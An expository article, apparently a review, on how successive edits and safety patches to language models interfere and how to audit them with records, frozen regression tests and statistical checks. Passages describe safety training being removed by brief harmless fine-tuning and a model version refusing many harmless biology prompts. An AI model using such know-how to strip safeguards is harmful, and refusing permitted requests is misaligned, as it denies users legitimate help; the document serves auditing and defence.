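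Tests on models that handle images and text support the same conclusion. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed much faster under unlearning than knowledge from the original training. In *PULSE* (2025), removing fine-tuned knowledge reduced the model's general ability by at most about 10 per cent, while removing original knowledge reduced it by more than 90 per cent. However, original knowledge is probably also more entangled with the model's other knowledge, so its strength may not be what causes these differences.

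These results show that well-learned answers are hard to remove. The evidence that they also make new answers harder to learn or recall, which is called proactive interference, depends on the editor. An editor that matches the batch solution makes a repeatedly written value hard to replace, while ROME overwrites it at once. AlphaEdit's weaker third round may partly reflect general damage rather than interference, and Ma and colleagues found that earlier edits slightly helped later ones.

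To test this directly, one could write the same old answer into three copies of a model, once in the first, three times in the second and ten times in the third, then apply the same new edit to each. If the new edit worked equally well in all three copies, the prediction would be wrong for that editing method.

### Recalling the old answer before an update

Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights or make anything in them unstable, so no experiment is needed to reject the literal prediction. Suppose a developer asks a model who the president is, gets the answer "Biden", closes the conversation and then applies the Trump edit. The editing program starts from the same weights as it would have without the question, so it computes the same change.

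If a developer left the old answer in the prompt while computing the edit, the extra text would change the internal vectors and perhaps the result. In reinforcement learning, a model does produce its current answer just before an update, and training then makes a low-scoring answer less likely. But the answer matters there because it serves as training data, so a stored copy could be used the same way a month later.

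The nearest analogue in language models is training that explicitly targets the old answer. Jung and colleagues, who cite human research on retroactive interference, gained only a few points this way. Nguyen and colleagues reduced outdated answers much more, though the flatter training in their method may explain part of the reduction. Neither method requires the model to have just recalled anything.

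Simulations can reproduce reconsolidation if their designers build in a process that causes it. *Neural-network models of memory consolidation and reconsolidation* (Helfer and Shultz, 2019) does this by modelling the exchange of receptors at the connections between brain cells. A standard language model has no counterpart to this exchange.

Several recent papers use "reconsolidation" to mean changes to an external memory that an AI agent consults while it works. In *HiMem* (2026), the agent keeps short notes and a fuller record of past episodes. When the answer to a question is missing from the notes but present in the record, the system checks for conflicts and adds the missing information to the notes. Performance using the notes alone improved markedly. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) uses feedback on the agent's answer to reorganise the part of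 a memory graph that the agent has just used. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) imitates the biological idea more closely. By default, a memory can be modified for 60 minutes after it is retrieved.

In these designs, retrieval allows an update because a programmer wrote that rule. An improvement shows that updating notes after use can help, but not that recall makes a stored memory easier to replace. Testing that would require applying the same update to the same entry with and without retrieving it first.

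*ZenBrain* (2026) also copies the idea that surprise determines what happens to a recalled memory. A small prediction error confirms the memory, larger ones edit it or merge it with the new information, and the largest creates a new episode. However, the paper reports that the production system stores no record of these events because of a mismatch with its database, and that its rollback function restores nothing.

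Rewriting a memory after every use can also do harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle in a set without any memory. It then condensed the correct solutions to those puzzles into notes, and failed 46 per cent of the same puzzles when it used the notes.

Unlearning changes what a model has learned. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) compares its approach to retrieval–extinction, a fear-reduction procedure whose effect Chalkia and colleagues failed to replicate. The comparison is not evidence that recall destabilises a model's weights.

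### Mixing and spacing

McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both lists when its training alternated between them, but that result doesn't show what happens to old material left out of the mix. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on the known facts in the mix stayed at 99 per cent, but accuracy on other known facts, which they had left out, peaked at 93 per cent and then fell to 78.

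A developer therefore has to choose what to replay. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* reduced forgetting by giving more weight to the examples it predicted a model would forget. Replay can still fail, as it did when Arif and colleagues used it to protect their toxicity patch.

Kaplan and colleagues protected the left-out facts better with self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after it had learned the question format, then penalised the model if its predictions moved away from the copy's while it learned the new facts. This cut the loss on left-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Methods that restrained the weights directly did little better than ordinary fine-tuning.

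*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) starts from the finding that people learn several tasks in succession with little interference but do worse when they train on them together, while standard deep networks do the opposite. Human performance therefore would not have predicted that mixing whole tasks during training helps models.

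The spacing of practice is harder to translate to language models. Underwood and Ekstrand's subjects spread their practice over four days, but a four-day pause between training runs does not change a model. A developer can only vary how many other updates separate two reviews of the same example. *MSSR* (2026) spaces reviews this way, based on an assumed forgetting curve in which each example's memory strength shrinks at every training step until the next review. Testing the human finding would require comparing two runs with the same number of reviews, spread out in one and bunched together in the other.

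### Interference inside the context window

A model can also confuse old and new information within its context window, the text it can read at once. This doesn't change the weights, so it is a different process from one edit damaging another.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the human test of proactive interference. They gave models a stream of values for 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. Every label received between 3 and 400 values, shuffled among those for other labels. Each doubling of the number of values lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Most errors were earlier values for the same label, although when the number of values was highest, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

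Length alone does not explain the decline. In streams of the same length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two labels, but was right less than 5 per cent of the time when it had to report all 46.

Instructions to forget a label's earlier values barely helped, and the wrong answers then tended to be values given just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting an invented question and reply, followed by a new request that introduced the remaining values. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. In people, accuracy levels off as old values accumulate, and human accuracy on the task is 99 per cent or more, according to the dataset's page, *pi-llm*.

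Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used the same kind of stream in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* and asked 39 models for the first value as well as the latest. With 300 values per label, average accuracy was about 25 per cent for the first value and 3 per cent for the latest. Every model did worse on the latest value across the whole range of loads, whereas people tested soon after learning usually have more trouble with the old answer.

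The gap varied widely between models. On a scale that runs to about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest ones, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. A model would score 22.0 if it got everything right with 3 values per label and nothing right with 10 or more. A drop that sudden may reflect trouble completing the task rather than interference.

Newer models can largely handle the simple version. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested models with 256 outdated values for one variable. GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. The latest models still often failed on much harder logs. After 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current contents correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both were correct in all 40 when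 they received the final state directly. Each operation in these logs depends on earlier ones, so one mistake can make the final answer wrong, and the test is therefore not a clean replication. Nine of the Opus runs also reached a length limit.

Guo and colleagues found that open models often still held the current value when they gave an old one. They trained a simple classifier to read it from Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors, and on these errors the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent. The model's attention had favoured the old values. In their simplified account, the values compete for attention, so if *k* old values and the current one all match the question equally well, the model picks the current one with probability

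1 / (k + 1)

The same fraction appears when an editor writes repeatedly to one key in a weight matrix, but the matrix blends the values into one, whereas a prompt keeps each of them intact. Guo and colleagues could therefore raise Mistral-7B's accuracy from 5 to 81 per cent just by redirecting its attention, and deleting the outdated lines would remove the competition altogether. Results from the context window are relevant to patches made of instructions, such as Grok's system prompt, but they can't show whether earlier edits to the weights block later ones.

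### How far the analogy goes

Some differences between people and models invalidate particular predictions. Human memories keep changing after learning, and sleep protects them, as Ekstrand's experiment showed. A model does not sleep, and its weights are the same after a year on a disk. A developer can also copy a model exactly or restore an earlier version, which nobody can do with a person's memory. Any prediction that depends on the passage of time, or on the way recall makes a memory changeable again, fails unless someone adds an equivalent process to the model.

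Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, added a sleep-like cycle to a tiny transformer with 793,000 weights. The cycle scores the stored entries in the context and turns attention away from outdated ones. With an interference depth of five updates, the model retrieved the current value 99.5 per cent of the time, while five alternatives stayed below 18 per cent. The cycle works because Xie trained a filter to recognise outdated entries, and the filter would presumably work as well without the comparison to sleep. It acts on the context, so it does not resolve conflicts in the weights.

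Defenders of the analogy can reply that some of its predictions don't depend on sleep or the passage of time. If two cues have overlapping representations and the learner stores both answers in the same adjustable connections, changing one answer will tend to change the other. Even Holton and colleagues' two-layer networks reproduced the human trade-off between learning a similar task quickly and retaining the old one. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and a set of transformers on a rule-learning task, and both responded very similarly to the variety and repetition of the examples.

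This reply accounts well for the effect of similar cues and partly for the survival of old answers, since a change to shared structure can hide many answers without erasing them. It does not support the prediction about recall. Mixing whole tasks also has opposite effects in people and networks, which shows that the two can respond differently to the same training schedule.

Even where the analogy holds, the algebra of overlapping keys, as well as psychology, predicts that similar cues interfere. The human experiments add controls that the algebra lacks. These controls distinguish a lost answer from one that is hard to retrieve, and new learning blocked by old learning from new learning that would have failed anyway. The controls are stronger in models because a model can be copied exactly, so two copies can differ only in whether they received the earlier change.

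## How to audit a model that has been patched more than once

An audit compares copies of a model to measure how each new patch affected the earlier ones. This requires a record of those patches and their tests, which is hard to reconstruct later.

### Keeping a record of every change

The table shows an invented record entry for the Trump edit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Name Donald Trump as the current US president |
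| Scope | Undated questions, and questions about dates from 20 January 2025 |
| Replaces | The Biden edit, on undated questions only |
| Location | The value matrices of five middle layers |
| Stored change | The difference in the weights, with the edit's keys and values |
| Tests | 100 questions, with a pass mark of 90 |
| Starting point | The saved copy of the model that received the edit |

Without the "Replaces" field, the Biden edit's failure on undated questions would look like damage. The entry includes the keys and values because a developer has to subtract them to remove an outdated edit from an editor's running totals. For a patch made by fine-tuning, the entry should also include the training examples, which are required for replay.

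Changes to the tests belong in the record too. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that keeps safety rules as clauses in the prompt and logs every proposed clause, including the rejected ones. In seven rounds of proposals for Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted two clauses. One of these failed at first because a platform error had left a gap in the results, which made one unsafe answer out of 89 look worse than one out of 90. The developers changed the acceptance rule to compare only items scored under both versions, and the clause passed. The log holds both decisions, so anyone can see that the same clause passed only after the rule changed.

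### Checking for overlap before a new patch

An auditor can first look for earlier edits with the same subject, even if they concern different relations, because Duan and colleagues found that such edits damage each other. A developer who stores the edits' keys can also measure their similarity directly.

The second check is for logical links, which key similarity doesn't reveal, as the contradictory marriage edits showed. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) automates part of this check with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples. When a new edit uses a reversible relation such as "husband", it also creates the inverse fact and checks both against the graph.

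The developer should compare the requests that trigger each behavioural patch and write some test prompts that trigger two patches at once. Otherwise, narrow patches can each pass their own tests without ever being tested together.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, propose a numerical check for duplicates. It uses the residual, the gap between the value an edit wants and the value the model already returns. In the MEMIT formula, writing the same fact again multiplies the residual by

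1 / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

so it shrinks towards zero. In their test, its length fell below 0.01 after 12 repetitions. A tiny residual therefore means that the edit is redundant, although the model may have learned the fact in its original training. A large one is harder to interpret, because a new fact and a contradiction of an old edit both produce it.

### Rerunning every earlier test

An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still make it fail problems it used to solve. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open models, such as Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points, but each new version failed at least 8 per cent of the HumanEval coding problems that the older version had solved. A single patch changes less than a whole new version, so it may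 cause fewer of these failures.

Rechecking only the answers the old model was unsure of would miss many of these failures. On multiple-choice questions, the old model's confidence helped predict which answers would break. In a random pair of one broken and one intact answer, it had been less confident in the broken one 65 to 84 per cent of the time. On HumanEval the figure was 44 to 64 per cent, close to chance. None of the other signals Sheng and Lu tried worked for every task and update.

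The tests should stay fixed. *Alteron* (2026), a testing tool for text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set after any change to the model version, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents. Testers check the new answers for broken constraints, such as weakened refusals, rather than for an exact match with the old text, and then accept the update or roll it back.

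Auditors should also keep the results for each patch separate. In a small manual comparison of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions remained stable while tasks requiring a structured data format drifted, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

### Reading the score table

The next table is an invented example with one row per patch and one column per point in time. Scores are percentages of 100 test prompts. The fourth change trains the model to answer briefly.

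| Test | After change 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biden edit: "Who became president in January 2021?" | 95 | 94 | 62 | 61 |
| 2. Malware patch: refusals | | 96 | 93 | 70 |
| 3. Trump edit: "Who is president?" | | | 80 | 79 |
| 4. Short-answer patch | | | | 97 |
| General knowledge | 70 | 70 | 69 | 69 |

A patch's forgetting score is the first number in its row minus the last. The scores are 34 points for the Biden edit (95 − 61), 26 for the malware patch (96 − 70) and 1 for the Trump edit (80 − 79). Their average, about 20 points, does not represent any of them well.

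The Biden edit lost 32 of its 34 points after the Trump edit, and the malware patch lost 23 of its 26 after the short-answer patch. A developer who tested only at the end could not have told which change caused each loss. General knowledge hardly changed, so the model had not collapsed.

The forgetting scores don't explain why the Trump edit started at only 80.

### Two controls that are usually missing

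The first control is to apply the new patch to a copy of the original, unpatched model. If the Trump edit scores 98 there and 80 on the patched model, the earlier changes lowered its score by 18 points. If it scores 81 on the original, the edit is weak even without them. Saved copies can also show which earlier change is responsible. If the edit scores 98 on the original model but 82 on a copy with only the Biden edit, the Biden edit accounts for most of the drop.

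The second control is to apply the two patches in reverse order. The developer first trains the model to answer briefly and then trains it to refuse malware requests. If both patches now score above 95, reordering solves the problem. If refusals stay near 70, the patches conflict in either order. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that order alone can determine whether edits succeed, but Arif and colleagues did not include this control in their test of three safety patches.

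Ten patches have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a developer can limit the reversed-order control to pairs where the table shows a loss. The control makes no sense when one patch deliberately replaces another, because applying the Biden edit last would bring back the outdated answer.

### Testing for suppressed behaviour

A patch can pass its own tests even though the model can still produce the old behaviour. The easiest way to check is to reword the test questions, as Gupta and colleagues did, or to add an irrelevant passage to the prompt, as Gu and colleagues did. Both changes made many edits fail.

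Linked facts are a harder test. In the *OneEdit* experiments on GPT-J, after MEMIT edited facts about American politicians, the model always answered the original question correctly but answered the reversed question correctly only 58 per cent of the time. With ROME, the figure for reversed questions was 24 per cent.

Testers should also prompt the model in other languages. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found in *Diff Mining* that comparing two models on multilingual text can reveal behaviours that don't show up with ordinary web text, because some changes appear only when a user writes in a particular language.

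In the last test, the developer briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmless data, retests it, and then discards it. A hundred examples may be enough, since that many list-format answers removed most of the safety training in Hsiung and colleagues' experiment. This test matters most for a patch that teaches one stock refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models to give a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer suited to each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning the unrelated sentence, which suggests that the refusal was not closely tied to the content of the request. The developer should also run the same fine-tune on a copy that never had the patch, to see what the fine-tune does by itself.

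If the company plans to compress the model, auditors should run all of these tests on the compressed version, because pruning can remove edits and bring back unlearned knowledge.

### How many test prompts are enough

After Arif and colleagues had trained their three patches in sequence, the model gave 72 safe answers to 77 harmful requests, or 94 per cent. For a share *p* of *n* answers, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

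[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a patch works on 72 of 77 test requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 86 to 97 per cent. A later patch could therefore lower that rate by several points without anyone noticing. With two separate samples of 77 requests, the developer would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 94 to about 79 per cent. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 89 per cent, the developer would need about 480 requests in each sample.

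Small samples can also make a patch look useful. In *Enmo Safety*, the second accepted clause lowered unsafe answers from 1.1 per cent to zero, a difference of one answer in 90, and changed nothing else the gate measured.

A test is much more sensitive when it uses the same prompts before and after the patch. Only the prompts whose results change then matter, and if the patch had no effect, changes in each direction should be equally likely. If six of 77 prompts go from pass to fail and none goes from fail to pass, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent, which is reasonable evidence of a regression.

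*RefusalBench* (2026) used this design on 141 biology prompts, running each prompt five times on each of three versions of Claude Opus. Based on the majority of the five answers to each prompt, versions 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on every prompt. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in four million tries. Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were to harmless requests, and version 4.7 was no better at detecting harmful ones. The paper also treats each run as a separate observation, but five answers to one prompt are not independent, so the count by prompt is more reliable evidence.

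*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families. This offers some reassurance, but individual answers can change even when a family's overall refusal rates stay similar. The direction of change isn't predictable either. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused considerably less often than their predecessors.

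Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so regression tests need large samples, as *You've Changed* (2025) notes. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. The paper suggests a silent change by the provider, but one failure could easily be random variation. Repeating the request 20 times on each day would have been more informative.

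### Rechecking dozens of patches

The more old patches a developer rechecks, the more false alarms they can expect. Suppose that 40 old patches are all intact and that each recheck has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. On average, two will appear broken, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. *RefusalBench* used it for its three comparisons. With 40 patches, the threshold becomes 0.125 per cent. Even if no prompts improve, a patch needs 11 new failures to count as broken, so real losses of six to ten prompts would go unreported.

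Retesting is usually better. The developer flags every patch that fails at the 5 per cent level and tests it again on fresh prompts held back for this purpose. An intact patch then has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing both tests, which means about one false alarm in ten audits of 40 patches. The drawback is that if each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a regression, the chance that both detect it is only 64 per cent. For a patch against malware or weapons, it makes more sense to treat the first failure as real until the patch passes the second test.

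*Alteron* used a fixed threshold for the size of the change to flag regressions across three updates to one classifier. It flagged 16 in 81 comparisons, and 11 were serious enough to block a release. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have produced about four flags by chance, so most of the 16 would probably appear again in a retest, but the threshold doesn't show which ones.

### Finding changes that no test covers

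Rerunning earlier tests detects only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Kocher and colleagues look for the rest by giving two versions of a model the same ordinary text. At each position, they subtract the old model's score for every possible next token from the new model's. They then count how often each token is among those with the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may favour "cake" even in text about something else.

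In a model with many hidden biases, this method found tokens related to about a third of them without any targeted questions. It can also separate several changes. One test model had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. Grouping tokens that rose together gave one cluster about baking and another about code. A third cluster, which nobody would have written a test for, consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents. But because the method missed about two-thirds of the biases in the first model, a clean result is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

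A simpler approach is to have a language model read both versions' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a method that breaks the models' internal vectors into interpretable features.

Auditing is harder for a developer who takes over a model without a patch record. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* trains a model to read an inserted answer from the edited weights. The trained model identified 91 to 99 per cent of the answers inserted with ROME, depending on which model was edited, but fewer than 3 per cent of those inserted with AlphaEdit. Other detectors classify individual facts as edited or unedited. *Position* (2025) points out that these detectors need training data and a list of facts to check, which the developer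 may not have.

### Choosing a remedy

Any repair is itself a new change, so it needs its own entry in the record and another run of the old tests.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original model and reapply all valid changes together | A saved original, and the keys and values or training data for every change | Cannot satisfy two changes that contradict each other |
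| Replay old examples while training the new patch | The earlier training examples | May not protect the earlier patch |
| Subtract a stored edit | The weight difference for that edit | Later edits may depend on it |
| Move the rule outside the weights | A prompt or retrieval system | The model may use the wrong entry |

For factual edits, the first remedy is usually the best, because a joint calculation takes every edit into account. It doesn't require computing each edit again. Zheng and colleagues show that if every stored weight change Δᵢ started from the same original weights, the joint change is

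Δ_joint = Σᵢ Δᵢ (C + KᵢKᵢᵀ)(C + Σⱼ KⱼKⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying each change by the bracketed matrix in its formula undoes the division. The developer can then add up the results and divide the total once by a matrix that covers all the edits. Leaving a withdrawn edit out of both the total and the matrix gives the joint change without it. When Zheng and colleagues combined ten sets of 500 edits to GPT-J this way, 99.1 per cent of the edits succeeded, compared with 99.3 per cent for a true joint edit and 54.7 per cent when they averaged the ten changes.

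If two edits contradict each other, the developer first has to choose which one to keep. In a test with 1,000 contradictory pairs, the model gave the preferred answer 37 per cent of the time when both edits were present. With the other edit dropped and the preferred one reinforced with related facts, it did so 78 per cent of the time.

Replay is the more natural choice for behavioural patches because they have no keys and values to combine. It has had mixed results, so the auditor needs to check the score table to see whether it worked.

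Rollback is the quickest remedy. OneEdit stores the weight change from every edit, and when a new edit contradicts an old one, it subtracts the old change before adding the new one. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with plain MEMIT after three successive edits to the same fact.

| Model and method | Success | Locality | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.7 | 32.8 | 54.4 |
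| GPT-J, OneEdit with MEMIT | 83.2 | 98.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 99.9 | 99.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, OneEdit with MEMIT | 85.2 | 99.4 | 85.9 |

Rollback prevented severe damage to unrelated answers on GPT-J, but the newer Qwen2-7B had no such damage to prevent. OneEdit's success rate was about 15 points lower on both models, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to mistakes in turning requests into triples and gaps in the knowledge graph. The gain on reversed questions comes from writing the inverse facts into the model, which a developer could do without rollback.

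Zhang and colleagues also report that OneEdit took 40 per cent less time than two ordinary edits and 70 per cent less than three, but they timed only one new edit for OneEdit. OneEdit therefore saves time when a fact changes back to an answer it has already stored, while a new answer still takes a full edit.

OneEdit says that rollback can "perfectly eliminate" an earlier edit, which is true of the most recent edit but not necessarily of an older one. In the earlier two-key example, the first edit added (10, 0) to the weights and the second added (−14.4, −10.8), so that the second key returned the intended −10. Subtracting the first edit leaves (−14.4, −10.8), and the second key now returns −18, because the second edit had compensated for the first. The OneEdit experiments would not have revealed this problem because they changed one fact repeatedly. After rolling back anything but the latest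 edit, a developer should retest every later edit or rebuild the joint change without the withdrawn edit.

Reversing an edit is much less reliable if the weight difference was not saved. Jiang and colleagues tried to undo 50 of 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B on ZsRE questions, using only the edited model. Their method restored the original output for 47 per cent of the 50 and left 49 per cent of the other 50 edits unchanged. Editing the model again to give its original answers did slightly worse on both measures. Saving the weight difference takes relatively little space.

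A company that still has the previous version can also send some requests to it while preparing a repair. Sheng and Lu tested this by routing the riskiest 10 per cent of requests to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain (1.8 points), because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one answers correctly.

Facts and rules that change often are better kept outside the weights, in a form that preserves their history. *EvoWiki* (Chen, Wang and Que, 2026) does this for decisions made over a series of meetings. When a decision changes, the system gives the old entry an end date, labels it "Overturned" and links it to the new entry, which is labelled "Active". It answers questions about the present from the active entry, and questions about an earlier date from the entry that was valid then. If the Biden and Trump entries were linked this way,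 a model would have the information to answer both the undated question and the dated ones.

The system averaged 60.1 per cent accuracy over six benchmarks. Its accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent when the researchers kept the same facts but removed the labels and links that mark old entries as replaced. The system's advantage over a model that read all the meeting records grew as facts changed more often. On questions about facts that had changed at most once, the system scored 71.0 per cent and the model scored 70.6. After four changes, the system scored 66.9 per cent and the model scored 61.2.

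Version chains don't eliminate conflicts. Chen and colleagues examined 212 of the system's errors and found that 15 per cent came from failing to mark an old entry as replaced and 13 per cent from reading an outdated entry. The model also has to read the whole collection for every question, which took about 17,000 tokens in their tests, compared with 3,500 for an ordinary retrieval system. That is practical for a few dozen rules but not for tens of thousands of facts.
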